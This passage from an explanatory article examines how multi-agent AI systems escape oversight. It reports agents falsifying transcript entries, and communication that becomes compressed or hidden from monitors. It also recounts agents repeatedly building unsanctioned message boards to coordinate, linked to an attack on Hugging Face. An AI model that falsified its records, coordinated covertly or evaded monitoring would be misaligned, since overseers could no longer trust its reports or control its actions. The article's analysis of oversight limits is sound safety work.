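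The same investigation shows the limits of this advantage. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were all small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. There was also far too much for the investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and these made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Reading each agent's record separately can also miss problems, as when the hacking group's individual tasks looked harmless. Messages may not stay readable either. Anderson points out that training agents to cooperate within a limited number of tokens pushes them to communicate more briefly. In the adapted setup on which Astra did so well, ARC Prize already couldn't see the reasoning that the software carried forward.

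The most direct way to find out is to test whole systems, as Shen and colleagues did when they gave the same work to a team of models and a single model. Developers have hardly begun to do this. In August 2026 Anderson found only two examples in the safety reports that accompany new models: a simulated business competition, and some basic tests of joint ability in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5. Such tests are feasible for a designed system, such as a software team with fixed roles, but a new arrangement would need new tests.

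Nobody designed the system that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody could have tested it beforehand. To anticipate it, OpenAI would have had to look for connections between agents that were supposed to have none. There were signs of these connections. Agents had been using improvised message boards since at least May, and on July 4 their heavy use of a shared software store caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the store on July 6, which erased the messages on it, but according to Anderson it didn't detect the board. It restarted the experiments on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 the agents had built another message board.
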